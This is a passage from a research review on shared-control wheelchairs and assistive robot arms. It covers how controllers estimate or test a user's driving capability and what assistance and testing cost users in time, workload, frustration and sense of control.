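Sorrento and colleagues took their manoeuvres from the Wheelchair Skills Test, a clinical assessment with 32 tasks for powered wheelchairs. A trained examiner passes or fails the driver on each task, with separate marks for performance and safety. The test covers abilities that a joystick log does not record, such as charging the batteries, reaching for objects and transferring out of the chair. In the logger study, new drivers failed 20% of their recorded attempts and experienced drivers failed 11%.

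In *Design and validation of an intelligent wheelchair towards a clinically-functional outcome*, Boucher, Atrash and colleagues (2013) tested nine regular wheelchair users and eight rehabilitation professionals on 15 tasks from the skills test. With an ordinary joystick, all 17 scored 100% for both performance and safety, so the scores couldn't rank them. A controller could use the skills test to find out whether a driver can do a manoeuvre, and joystick counts to find out how easily she does it.

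### Comparing a driver with other patients

In *Reactive adapted assistance for wheelchair navigation based on a standard skill profile*, Fdez-Carmona, Urdiales and Sandoval set the driver's share of control by comparing her with other people in the same situation. For comparison, they used recordings collected over three years from more than 80 volunteers, most of them inpatients at a rehabilitation hospital in Rome, who drove a wheelchair without help. Software sorted the recordings into 32 kinds of situation according to the nearby obstacles and the direction of the goal.

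The software gives each joystick command an efficiency score, which is the average of three parts. Smoothness is high when the command stays close to the chair's current heading, directness is high when it points at the next waypoint, and safety is high when it points away from the nearest obstacle. The typical efficiency ranged from 36% in the hardest situation to 99% in the easiest. The chair then combines the two commands:

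motion = K × driver's efficiency × driver's command + (1 − K) × controller's efficiency × controller's command

K is 0.5 when the driver matches the benchmark, rises when she does better, and falls when she does worse. Suppose her command scores 0.6 and the controller's scores 0.8. At K = 0.5, her command gets 0.30 / 0.70, or 43% of the weight. If the benchmark for that spot is only 0.4, she is doing better than most, and K might rise to 0.6, which gives her 53%. In an easy corridor with a benchmark of 0.9, the same score would lower K and reduce her control. Comparing her with a local benchmark is a sensible way to allow for difficulty without having to define a perfect driver.

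Nine inpatients with conditions such as stroke and tetraplegia drove the same route with K fixed at 0.5 and with K varying. With the variable K, the controller's contribution fell for every patient, from an average of 67% to 55%. Average efficiency rose from 35% to 65%, and average time fell from 132 to 52 seconds. If the patients drove with the fixed K first, practice could account for some of this improvement.

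One patient's results show how badly fixed help can distort an estimate of ability. He had good cognitive scores and needed little help in daily life, but he fought the controller. With fixed help he took 190 seconds and had the lowest efficiency of the nine. With variable help he took 45 seconds and had the third highest. His disagreement score, which measures the angle between his commands and the chair's motion, fell from 21.5% to 0.8%. A controller that had judged him by the first run would have ranked him last and probably given him even more of the help he was resisting. (Collier and colleagues propose using the same angle to estimate a user's sense of agency during a task, so a large angle may be a sign of unwanted help rather than poor driving.)

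A related weakness is that the benchmark comes from volunteers who drove alone, whereas the controller scores its current driver while helping her. Aronson and Short found that people steer differently when they have help, so her score may reflect how she has adapted to the controller.

Urdiales describes how software can build a profile of a driver's skills while she drives. Urdiales also tested assistance based on these profiles with 18 stroke patients. A profile is more useful than a single score because it can show, for example, that a driver copes well in corridors but needs help near obstacles on her left.

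### Measuring the driver in advance

*Adaptable navigational assistance for intelligent wheelchairs* (Vanhooydonck, Demeester and colleagues, 2010) fits a model to each driver instead of comparing her with a group. The framework continuously estimates where she wants to go and whether she needs help getting there. Fdez-Carmona and colleagues say that training such a model can involve a standard driving course, on which software compares the driver's commands with ideal ones. They object that no single command is ideal, and that a driver who copes in her own way needs no help.

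A personal model should fit an unusual driver better than a group average does, but it can go out of date. Nejati Javaremi and Argall point out that this model, a neural network, can't adapt during use and needs a large amount of new data whenever the driver's skill or surroundings change. If a driver's multiple sclerosis gets worse, she has to go through the training again or accept help based on her earlier ability.

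Taha, Valls Miró and Dissanayake (2008), in *POMDP-based Long-term User Intention Prediction for Wheelchair Navigation*, also measure the driver's ability before assisting her, but for a narrower purpose. Their wheelchair keeps a running estimate of which room she is heading for and handles the detailed steering. A joystick calibration estimates how often she gives the wrong signal in each direction. As in Gopinath and colleagues' sip-and-puff method, the more often she does so, the less each signal changes the controller's estimate of her goal.

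The system reached the right destination in all 289 simulated tasks, but the researchers had used the same tasks to build the model. They also ran it successfully on a real wheelchair. Although the calibration measures a kind of capability, the controller uses the result only to interpret the driver's signals. It doesn't update the error rates as she drives or estimate whether she could steer part of the way herself.

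### Asking what the driver meant

Unlike Taha and colleagues' wheelchair, the voice-controlled wheelchair in Atrash and Pineau's *A Bayesian Method for Learning POMDP Observation Parameters* can ask its driver questions. Its controller has seven actions: six movements and a request for more information. If the driver says "turn left", which the speech recogniser easily confuses with "turn right", the controller asks before it moves. If the driver says "stop", it acts at once because no other command sounds similar.

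The software also learns which errors the recogniser tends to make. It keeps 20 candidate models, and after each exchange somebody must supply the correct action. The software then shifts its estimates towards the models that would have chosen that action, and every 1,000 steps it replaces the three worst. In simulation, the learned models chose the correct action more often over time, but another program supplied that action at every step for tens of thousands of steps, far more feedback than a real driver could give.

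Boucher and colleagues tested a fuller version on a real wheelchair, with 27 possible commands and four clarifying questions. The chair could pass through doorways, park and follow walls by itself. The nine wheelchair users gave an average of 130 commands per session. The chair asked 21 questions, about one for every six commands, and took 5 wrong actions, even though the recogniser got 19% of words wrong. The questions therefore seem to have prevented many mistakes.

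The users scored 95% for performance and 97% for safety using voice control, slightly below their perfect joystick scores. Only two-thirds passed the 180° turn in place. The delay of about two seconds between a spoken command and the movement probably contributed, as did the limited choice of turning angles. Matching the joystick was a demanding standard, because these drivers averaged more than six years of joystick experience and had about half an hour of training with the automated mode. The trial included no one who drives poorly, so it couldn't show whether the chair helps such people.

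The chair asked the driver only about what she had said, never about whether she could get through a doorway unaided. It offered everyone the same automatic manoeuvres.

### Changing the help to see what happens

Two studies varied how much help a driver received. In the first, *Context-Based Filtering for Assisted Brain-Actuated Wheelchair Driving* (Vanacker, Millán and colleagues, 2007), the researchers changed the amount of help themselves. Two able-bodied people steered a simulated wheelchair with brain signals. A classifier turned the signals into probabilities for left, right and forward, and a filter multiplied these by probabilities based on the surroundings. For example, if the classifier gives right 0.5, left 0.3 and forward 0.2, but there is a wall on the right, the filter might multiply these by 0, 0.5 and 0.5, leaving left as the best choice at 0.15.

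The researchers sometimes switched the filter on or off between sessions without telling the drivers. The table shows how often the first driver reached the goal within four minutes.

| Day | With the filter | Without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 40% |
| 3 | 86% | 67% |
| 4 | 80% | 60% |
| 5 | 60% | 100% |

A controller that used only the filtered sessions would estimate that this driver had got worse by day 5. The unfiltered sessions suggest that the driver had learned to steer well and the filter had become a hindrance. The daily percentages may come from as few as five sessions in each condition, so the reversal could be partly chance. Still, it illustrates why a controller needs occasional sessions with less help. Vanacker and colleagues suggest switching the filter off automatically when performance gets high.

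The hidden changes also affected the results. One driver had learned to turn around in a corridor when facing the wrong way. The filter was designed on the assumption that drivers want to go forward, so it blocked most of the commands for this turn, and a strategy that worked in one mode failed in the other. As with catch trials, some of the poor results probably reflect confusion about these changes rather than a lack of skill.

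In the second study, *Shared Control of an Electric Wheelchair Considering Physical Functions and Driving Motivation* (Xi and Shino, 2020), the controller changed the help itself, using reinforcement learning to set the driver's share of control separately for speed and turning. For each 20 cm square of the route and each rough heading, the software keeps a score for every available setting. It chooses among the settings with the same exponential rule used in models of users' commands, with scores in place of values, and β sets how strongly it favors higher scores. If two settings score 2 and 1, the controller picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 4. The rest of the time it tries the other setting and updates that setting's score. Scores rise when the chair makes progress and reaches its goal, and fall when it collides, changes speed suddenly or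 takes control away from the driver. This last penalty is meant to keep the driver involved, because too much automatic driving could weaken the driver's remaining physical abilities.

Ten volunteers with simulated impairments drove around a left-hand corner in virtual reality. In one condition, a restraint limited how far the thumb could push the joystick to the left. In the other, the software tripled the steering input whenever a turn command lasted more than 0.3 seconds, which made people oversteer. In one example with the restraint, the controller had taken over most of the turning by the seventh run but left most of the speed control to the driver. This was a good division because the restraint affected only steering, and the controller reached it without any information about the restraint.

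In the oversteering condition, seven people adjusted their steering as the help changed. The other three kept giving the same commands and let the controller adapt, until the chair was close to driving itself. All ten had the same simulated impairment, so the difference came from how they responded to the help. The controller learns which settings work but not why, so it may give a passive driver more help than they need.

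It also has to learn about each corner separately, because it has no general estimate of her abilities like the one in Sun and colleagues' method.

### How many of these wheelchairs probe for capability?

None of the seven systems chooses an action because of what it would reveal about the driver's ability.

| System | How it learns about the driver | What it estimates | Who or what tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
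| Fdez-Carmona and colleagues | Watches | Efficiency compared with other patients | 9 hospital inpatients |
| Vanhooydonck and colleagues | Watches, using a personal model | Goal and need for help | Simulation and a real wheelchair |
| Taha and colleagues | Watches, after a joystick calibration | Destination | Simulated tasks and a real wheelchair |
| Atrash and Pineau | Asks | Intended command | Simulation |
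| Boucher and colleagues | Asks | Intended command | 9 wheelchair users and 8 rehabilitation professionals |
| Vanacker and colleagues | Watches, while researchers switch help on and off | Intended direction | 2 able-bodied volunteers |
| Xi and Shino | Varies help | Best share of control at each place | 10 volunteers with simulated impairments |

Xi and Shino's controller comes closest to probing the driver's ability. It occasionally chooses a lower-scoring setting, partly to learn how the driver and chair perform together, and this is a probe in the broad sense. But it doesn't maintain a belief about her ability or calculate which setting would be most informative. The two systems that ask questions do weigh information against delay, but the information is about her commands rather than her ability. The title of a 2005 paper by Horiguchi and Sawaragi, *Effects of probing behaviors to adapt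 machine autonomy in shared control systems*, shows that the idea of probing in shared control isn't new.

A designer could build a true capability probe from parts of these systems. The controller could keep a skill profile with a separate estimate of the driver's ability in each kind of situation. It could reduce its help where an estimate is uncertain and changing that estimate would change the help she gets. It could then record whether she got through and count her joystick movements.

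### What makes probing a wheelchair driver difficult?

Confined spaces are the best places to test a driver, but they are also among the most dangerous. Sorrento and colleagues found the clearest differences there, and the chair has little room to recover from a mistake. The controller can't be relied on to prevent every collision. Boucher and colleagues recorded 4.7 collisions and 1.8 lighter scrapes per kilometre with their automated chair. None was serious, and an earlier intelligent wheelchair had 17 collisions per kilometre, but many of the contacts happened because objects entered the lasers' blind spots in tight spaces, where a probe would need the most protection. These figures support the precaution taken in the doorway trial described earlier, where a therapist was ready to stop the chair.

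They also show that a collision may not be the driver's fault. Some contacts occurred because reflective metal on wall corners confused the lasers, or because the driver's feet had knocked the sensors out of line. A controller that counted these contacts as driving errors would lower its estimate of the driver's ability because of faulty measurements.

Both studies that varied the driver's help used simulated wheelchairs, partly for safety. Simulation let the researchers change the help freely, but drivers who can't get hurt may steer more boldly than they would in a real corridor. Neither study tested disabled drivers, so the results can't show how well people with real impairments would cope with such changes.

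Fatigue limits how many tests a driver can take and also affects the results. Vanacker and colleagues let their volunteers rest while driving because brain control demands a lot of concentration. The volunteers sometimes rested just as they reached a junction, which made their driving look worse. Xi and Shino chose 20 cm squares for their map partly to reduce the effort of training. In simulation, the controller needed about 10 runs to learn with 20 cm squares and more than 30 with 10 cm squares. With 30 cm squares, it still hadn't settled after 50 runs. Their volunteers often felt that training took too long if it exceeded 15 runs, so the 10 cm map would have been impractical.

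Another option is to let the driver adjust the wheelchair's help herself. Cowan, Fregly and colleagues (2012) warn in *Recent trends in assistive technology for mobility* that switching modes by hand can be tiring and mentally demanding, while fixed rules for automatic switching may not suit the individual. Collier and colleagues let users of a robot arm set their own share of control at any time during a task. A wheelchair driver's choice of setting would show how much control she wants, but not how much she can handle.

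Even an accurate result may apply only to one day and one interface. A driver's ability can change with practice, fatigue and disease. Nejati Javaremi and Argall also mention pain, and Xi and Shino add that room temperature and the way a driver holds the joystick can matter for people with very weak muscles. In Vanacker and colleagues' study, the share of the second driver's brain signals that were classified correctly rose from 47% to 63% over the first three days, then fell again.

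The interface can matter just as much. One participant in Nejati Javaremi and Argall's study wore a neck brace and couldn't use the head switches. When the rehabilitation professionals drove Boucher and colleagues' automated chair, they averaged 0.1 collisions each with a keyboard and 1.2 by voice, with the same navigation software running. A controller should therefore keep a separate estimate for each interface and increase its uncertainty over time. If a driver changes from a joystick to head switches, the controller can still use her old results as evidence that she can judge a gap and plan a turn, but it has to test again whether she can steer through the gap.

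## What do testing and shared control cost the user?

A controller that keeps a separate estimate for each interface, and retests whenever an estimate goes out of date, could test its driver often. How much testing she will tolerate depends on the user burden, which is the time, effort, attention, frustration and loss of control that a system imposes on its user.

Shared control imposes a burden on users even if it never tests them, and many researchers have measured that burden. Far fewer have measured the burden of a probe, and most of their probes were questions or movements meant to reveal a goal or a preference rather than capability. If a driver dislikes a wheelchair that sometimes hands her the steering to test her, a single rating at the end of the day can't show whether she dislikes the tests or the help she gets between them.

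### How researchers measure burden

| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Seconds needed to finish a task | Effort and annoyance, and often the people who never finished |
| Number of inputs | Joystick movement, button presses or changes of control mode | How hard each input is for this user |
| Secondary task | Performance on a second job done at the same time | Frustration and loss of control |
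| NASA-TLX | The user's ratings of six kinds of workload | Which moment caused the workload |
| System Usability Scale | Agreement with ten statements about the system | The cost of a single feature, such as a probe |
| Stated preference | Which system the user would choose | The reason, and whether the choice would last |

Time is the easiest measure to collect. *CoNav Chair* (2025) compares shared, automatic and manual driving with 21 people, partly on completion time and path length. But average times can mislead if they leave out failures. In *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users* (Styler, Deng and colleagues, 2025), people used a joystick to steer a robot arm and open a cabinet. Only 39% of attempts succeeded within five minutes, so an average over the successful ones would leave out most attempts.

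Input counts have a similar weakness. A falling count usually means less work, but it also falls when a user gives up and lets the controller take over, as some of Aronson and Short's players did.

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a common workload questionnaire. In the version that Styler and colleagues used, people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration from 0 to 100, and the score is the average. An average can hide the rating that matters most. Somebody who rates frustration at 100 and everything else at 10 scores 25, the same as somebody who rates all six at 25.

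Banerjee and colleagues, whose feeding robot decides when to ask the diner a question, used a shorter version. They asked about frustration too, but their workload score counts only three answers:

workload = 0.4 × mental or physical demand + 0.2 × time pressure + 0.4 × effort

A robot that minimizes this score could ask very annoying questions without raising it, as long as they were easy to answer. Banerjee and colleagues also acknowledge known problems with the questionnaire, including its subjectivity and its tendency to overemphasize task difficulty.

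The System Usability Scale has ten statements, alternately positive and negative, which people rate from 1 to 5. Each positive statement adds its rating minus 1, each negative one adds 5 minus its rating, and the total is multiplied by 2.5 to give a score out of 100. Someone who answers 3 to every statement scores 50.

All six measures leave out danger, which researchers usually track by counting collisions. They also leave out any gradual loss of skill, which wouldn't show up in a session of an hour or two.

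### Faster robot arms that people don't always prefer

The user studies by Javdani and colleagues measured only the burden of assistance, because hindsight optimization never acts to gather information. In the first study, 10 people with robotics experience used a robot arm to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, once with each of two systems. One system used hindsight optimization and helped from the start, while the other blended in help as its confidence in the predicted goal increased.

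People finished significantly faster and moved the joysticks significantly less with hindsight optimization than with blending, but they felt less in control. If anything, they preferred blending. When asked whether they would like to use each system, they gave blending an average of 4.9 out of 7 and hindsight optimization 4.1, but this difference was not significant and, with 10 people, could easily be chance.

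The recorded movements help explain why opinions differed. Some people who preferred hindsight optimization let the arm make most of the movements and pushed only to correct its choice of object. People who preferred blending often pushed against hindsight optimization's help, though one of them still finished sooner with it. Several participants thought they might come to like the faster system with more practice.

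In the second study, 22 able-bodied people tried to spear a chosen piece of food, making five attempts each with direct control, blending, hindsight optimization and full autonomy. With more help, they took less time and used the joystick less, except that blending was not significantly faster than direct control. Eight people never changed control mode with hindsight optimization. Participants felt less in control with every increase in help, but this time they ranked hindsight optimization significantly above blending.

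The timing of the help probably made the difference. The hardest part, turning the fork to point down, came at the start, before the blending system had a confident estimate of the goal. The system helped later, with the part that people could already do well, and Javdani and colleagues report that this added to users' frustration. A controller that could estimate which part of a task its user found hard would be more likely to help at the right moment. This supports estimating capability, though not necessarily probing.

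Full autonomy was fastest, but the system chose the food. People tended to rank it below direct control, although the difference was not statistically significant. One participant said it "made me feel inadequate".

Power-wheelchair users were just as divided in the study by Styler and colleagues, which also measured assistance rather than probes. The twelve participants, who had never used a robot arm, used one to get a drink from a dispenser and prepare popcorn. In the assisted mode, they steered the arm roughly into place and tapped a circle on a touchscreen, and the arm then did the precise part. Median workload fell significantly and by a large amount, from 40.4 to 22.5 for the drink and from 50.4 to 24.6 for the popcorn. Usability scores rose only slightly, from 67.5 to 72.5 for the drink and from 65 to 72.5 for the popcorn, and neither change was statistically significant.

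Six people preferred the assisted mode, five preferred the joystick and one liked both. Those who chose the joystick valued control, flexibility and the chance to practise, and several wanted to beat the automatic system's time. Those who chose assistance liked having less to think about, especially on days when they were tired. Everyone used the assisted mode first, so practice should have favored the joystick, although fatigue may have had the opposite effect.

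*Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) examines how many decisions a feeding robot should leave to its user. Ten people with mobility impairments ate fruit from the robot's fork. In the low-autonomy mode, they told the robot how to pick up the fruit, how to bring it to the mouth and when to do so. In the partly automatic modes, the robot made one of those three decisions, and the researchers added errors to some trials.

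The participants agreed that the low-autonomy mode took more effort than full autonomy, but automating one decision out of three didn't noticeably reduce the effort. They said they would accept an error rate of about 30% when the robot was picking up food and 25% when it was bringing food to the mouth in return for more autonomy. Neither they nor eight more people who watched videos of the robot showed a significant preference among the modes. The results suggest that removing a little work isn't enough to make people prefer a more autonomous mode, though the samples are too small to show that autonomy makes no difference.

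### Attention and responsiveness in wheelchairs

Wheelchair users often need to attend to other things while driving. Carlson and Demiris, in *Collaborative Control for a Robotic Wheelchair*, cite a survey of 111 users in which 87% went shopping in their wheelchairs, which requires them to search the shelves and avoid other people. A slow controller that lets the driver look around may therefore be more useful to her than a fast one.

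In *Increasing robotic wheelchair safety with collaborative control* (2010), a distracting second task made most participants crash when they drove without help. With help, they drove safely and did better on the second task. Carlson and Demiris combined a second task with eye tracking in a larger study of 21 healthy people and one wheelchair user. People collided several times without help. With it, they drove more safely, gave less attention to driving and had a lower mental workload. The wheelchair user showed a similar pattern, though she felt the controller sometimes "overcompensated" by taking too wide a detour.

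The evidence on attention is mixed. *Using Visual Attention to Evaluate Collaborative Control Architectures for Human Robot Interaction* reports that the researchers expected assisted drivers to need less visual attention, but the drivers' gaze patterns suggested they needed more. This may be because drivers have to watch a controller whose next move they can't predict. If so, a controller that probes unpredictably could require even more attention. The secondary-task method would be a good way to test this.

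Help that saves the driver effort can also hide what the driver is able to do. *Collaborative control in human wheelchair interaction reduces the need for dexterity* reports that people made fewer corrective joystick movements going through doorways when they had help. By Sorrento and colleagues' measure, a new driver with help would look like an experienced one. The paper also warns that poorly designed assistance could cause the user's own abilities to deteriorate.

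Jiang, Warnell and Stone (2021), in *Goal Blending for Responsive Shared Autonomy in a Navigating Vehicle*, measured the frustration of steering a chair that doesn't respond. Their baseline was a weighted average of the driver's and controller's commands, which could almost ignore the driver near obstacles. In their alternative, the joystick moves a target point 2 metres ahead of the chair, the software shifts the target away from obstacles, and a planner steers towards it. A push on the joystick therefore always changes where the chair is going. (They note that Erdogan and Argall's 2017 wheelchair system, which filters the driver's commands through the robot's, can also ignore the driver in some situations.)

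Twenty students drove a simulated wheelchair with both systems, half starting with each. The two systems performed about equally well at an open doorway. When two pedestrians stood near the door, drivers backed up an average of 2.29 times with the weighted average and 0.12 times with the moving target. With the moving target, they also finished significantly faster, steered for less of the time and kept closer to the path the researchers had marked. On average, they agreed that the moving-target system was responsive and disagreed that the weighted-average system was.

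This study also measured the burden of assistance, but one of its findings is relevant to probes. The only drivers who backed up with the moving-target system had first used the weighted average and got stuck. They said they had stepped in early to avoid getting stuck again, although the new system would have taken them through. A bad experience during a test could likewise make a driver work harder afterwards. If her extra steering looked like poor control, it would also distort the next estimate of her ability.

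### What care-home residents wanted

In *Intelligent wheelchair control strategies for older adults with cognitive impairment*, Viswanathan, Zambalde and colleagues (2016) studied 10 care-home residents aged 62 to 98 with mild to moderate cognitive impairment, the people who might need an intelligent wheelchair most. Each resident made 45 trips in a powered wheelchair over five days, while a researcher simulated the controller with a second joystick.

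The residents tried three modes. The basic safety mode slowed the chair near an obstacle and stopped it before a collision, but left the steering to the driver. The steering-correction mode turned the chair away from obstacles, and the automatic mode did all the driving. Residents ranked the modes after each of five tasks, such as entering an elevator or parking at a table, which gave 50 comparisons for each pair of modes.

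| Comparison | Preferred the first mode | Preferred the second | No preference | Odds ratio for the first (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering correction or basic safety | 56% | 18% | 26% | 2.14 (1.31 to 3.52) |
| Steering correction or automatic | 52% | 34% | 14% | 1.79 (1.09 to 2.93) |
| Automatic or basic safety | 52% | 36% | 12% | 1.20 (0.72 to 1.98) |

An odds ratio of 2.14 means that the odds of a resident choosing steering correction were 2.14 times the odds of choosing basic safety. Each resident supplied five of the 50 rankings in each row, so these intervals are probably too narrow. None of the differences was significant within any single task.

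The reasons for the rankings are clearer from the residents' comments than from the numbers. Residents disliked the basic mode because it kept stopping, and some found the automatic mode frightening or wanted to drive themselves. But one man with Parkinson's disease said he would use automatic driving when his symptoms were bad and drive himself at other times. A woman who often fell asleep in the automatic mode worried that she would "forget how to drive". The most experienced driver said the system made no difference to him and he wouldn't use it.

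These preferences support giving different amounts of help to different people, and to the same person on different days, but they don't show that residents would accept tests to find the right amount. The closest evidence is from the man with Parkinson's, who said that in a new environment a driver should have "the chance to try it out first" before resorting to the automatic mode. He wanted the chair to provide safety first, then training, and only then to compensate for what the driver couldn't do.

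### What a probe itself costs

Banerjee and colleagues measured the burden of one kind of probe, questions from the robot. In their online study, people answered questions every one or two minutes, in some conditions while also adding numbers or transcribing a video. The questions ranged from identifying a piece of food to explaining why the robot had failed to pick it up. The study took about an hour and a half.

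The small gap in workload ratings between participants with and without mobility limitations was statistically significant, but ratings varied so much within each group that the gap was only about a seventh of a standard deviation. Some of the gap could come from slight differences in how the questions were worded. On one question, participants with mobility limitations rated how mentally or physically demanding the task was, while the others rated only mental demand.

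When 19 people ate with the real robot, it asked them questions selectively in one condition, always in another and never in a third. Its success score was 26% higher when it asked selectively than when it never asked, and the change in workload was 47% lower than when it always asked. It mostly asked about the banana, which is soft and hard to spear, and handled the carrot and cantaloupe itself. This is the best evidence here that choosing when to probe reduces the burden on the user. However, telling a robot how to pick up a banana is much easier than driving through a narrow doorway, and it doesn't expose the user to failing in front of a therapist.

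The effect of probes that move the device is harder to isolate. The time savings in Brooks and Szafir's multitasking study can't be attributed to the probes, because ordinary shared autonomy saved time too. Users don't always mind the difficulty when help is withdrawn. Srivastava and colleagues' driving students found reduced help harder but about equally useful.

How much a request bothers the user depends on the setting. In another part of the study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, people who ate alone preferred to control the robot by voice, while those who ate with a caregiver preferred a screen. One participant said that the voice system interrupted the conversation, though another was happy to give a spoken order and carry on talking. A spoken request to drive through a doorway could also interrupt a conversation if the driver is with friends. In the care home, one resident got tired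 of the wheelchair's voice and wanted the chair to act without spoken explanations.

Pausing may be a less burdensome way to test the user. In some trials, the feeding robot deliberately waited five seconds after the diner opened their mouth, and no participant perceived this as an error. A wheelchair controller could wait a few seconds before taking over at a doorway and record whether the driver starts steering. The wait could irritate a user who already finds the device slow, as several of the diners did. Styler and colleagues' participants sometimes grew impatient and interrupted the arm while it was lining up, and two of those interruptions led to a partly opened microwave door.

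### Does an early test save effort later?

The case for testing is strongest when poorly chosen help wastes the user's time every day. In Fdez-Carmona and colleagues' wheelchair study, adjusting the help to the driver saved an average of 80 seconds per trip. If a 40-minute assessment, as long as the two-part arm-reaching test, led to the same saving, the user would recover the time spent on it after 30 trips, which might take a regular user a week or two. The patient who fought the controller and saved 145 seconds would need 17 trips.

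This calculation overstates the benefit of testing. Practice may explain part of the saving, and the controller produced the saving without a separate test, by scoring the driver while she drove. A separate test is worth the time only if it finds something that ordinary driving doesn't. The calculation also counts every minute equally, although 40 minutes of difficult steering may tire someone for the rest of the day.

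Styler and colleagues first planned a single six-hour session. The first five participants became so tired that several struggled to concentrate, even with breaks and snacks, and the researchers left their data out of the analysis. They then split the session into two visits of up to three hours and shortened the tasks.

The same study included a short ability test that is a good model. Before the main tasks, each person had to use the arm to press a large button, flip a switch and push down a door handle, with two minutes allowed for each, so the test took six minutes at most. Anyone who failed got more training rather than being excluded. A wheelchair clinic could run a similar test whenever a driver changes her interface.

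Embarrassment is harder to weigh because none of the questionnaires covers it. One care-home resident remembered trying a powered wheelchair and being turned down because she wasn't a good driver. But the comment about feeling inadequate under full autonomy suggests that a controller that never tests people can also humiliate them. The people who wanted to beat the automatic arm might even enjoy a test.

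People also tend to blame the device when they fail. In the feeding study by Javdani and colleagues, 19 participants failed at least once under direct control, but only two commented on their own performance. Others said the system "seemed off" or blamed the joystick or their view of the plate. A driver who scrapes a door during a hidden test may conclude that her wheelchair is faulty. Telling her about the test would protect her trust in the chair, but it might make the failure feel more like her own.

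Danger to the user is a firmer limit on testing. Viswanathan and colleagues didn't include a mode without assistance, because five of their 10 participants had already been refused a powered wheelchair and driving one unaided would have put them at serious risk. A controller for such users shouldn't withdraw all its help to test them. It could switch to something like the basic safety mode, which lets the driver choose the path but stops the chair before a collision, and record how often it had to do so. Residents liked this mode least overall, so the tests should be short.

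Their memory problems also rule out the earlier precaution of having the driver agree in advance to tests at unpredictable times. The researchers explained before each session that a person was controlling parts of the chair, but some residents seemed to forget this while driving. A driver who forgets that she agreed to a surprise test will experience it as a malfunction, so the controller should tell her when each test begins and let her refuse.

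Letting users decide when tests happen might reduce the burden for others too. *Preserving Sense of Agency* reports that people felt a strong sense of agency with a robot they had programmed themselves, even though it acted on its own. They wanted more direct control when a mistake could be serious, such as when preparing a snack for a child with allergies. By analogy, a driver may accept a schedule of tests she set herself but still want to be asked before one in a crowded shop.

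A quiet corridor is a safe place for a test, but success there doesn't show that the driver can cope with distractions. Most participants in the 2010 wheelchair experiment did not crash until they had a second task to do. After the driver has passed the quiet version, a therapist could add a simple task, such as a conversation, and keep the controller ready to stop the chair.

### Do results from able-bodied volunteers carry over?

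Volunteers in Javdani and colleagues' study and wheelchair users in Styler and colleagues' study often did not prefer the system that saved them the most work. The studies involved different people, robot arms and tasks, which makes their agreement more informative. A designer can reasonably assume that speed alone won't make users happy, whether or not they have an impairment.

The effort involved carries over much less well. Javdani and colleagues' able-bodied participants generally speared their food within two minutes under direct control. One participant in the study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who already had access to a robot arm, estimated that he would need about 45 minutes to pick up a piece of fruit and bring it to his mouth under direct control. The extra control that a volunteer may enjoy would leave him waiting while his food went cold.

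Disabled users also differ among themselves. The six people with more severe limitations in that study rated the robot as significantly more useful than the four with milder ones did, so an average of the two groups' ratings would fit neither group. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think people with milder limitations expected more of the robot.

Banerjee and colleagues tested the question more directly, in simulation. They gave their robot one of two workload models and scored its choices with a third, based on people with limitations and therapists simulating those limitations. The score was 0.4 times task success minus 0.6 times the increase in workload. It averaged 0.27 when the robot's model came only from people without limitations, and 0.37 when it came from everyone. The results varied a lot between runs, but the difference supports including disabled people from the start. Including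 data from able-bodied people also slightly reduced the model's prediction error, from 0.066 to 0.058, although that gap is well within the variation between tests.

Recruiting enough disabled participants is difficult but possible. Banerjee and colleagues report a median of six such participants in studies of assistive robots. Goldau, Pascher and colleagues recruited 24 people with limited upper-limb mobility in *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application*, for 81 trials with a robot arm and three input devices. But a few hours in a laboratory can't show how people feel about a monthly test after a year.

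Volunteers also have less to lose. A care-home resident who fails a driving test may lose permission to use her powered wheelchair, a risk that an able-bodied student in a simulator doesn't face. The resident therefore has good reason to find the same test more stressful, and perhaps to avoid it. A clinic could reduce that pressure by using the controller's everyday tests only to adjust how it helps her, and by deciding whether to take the chair away in a separate assessment that she knows about in advance.
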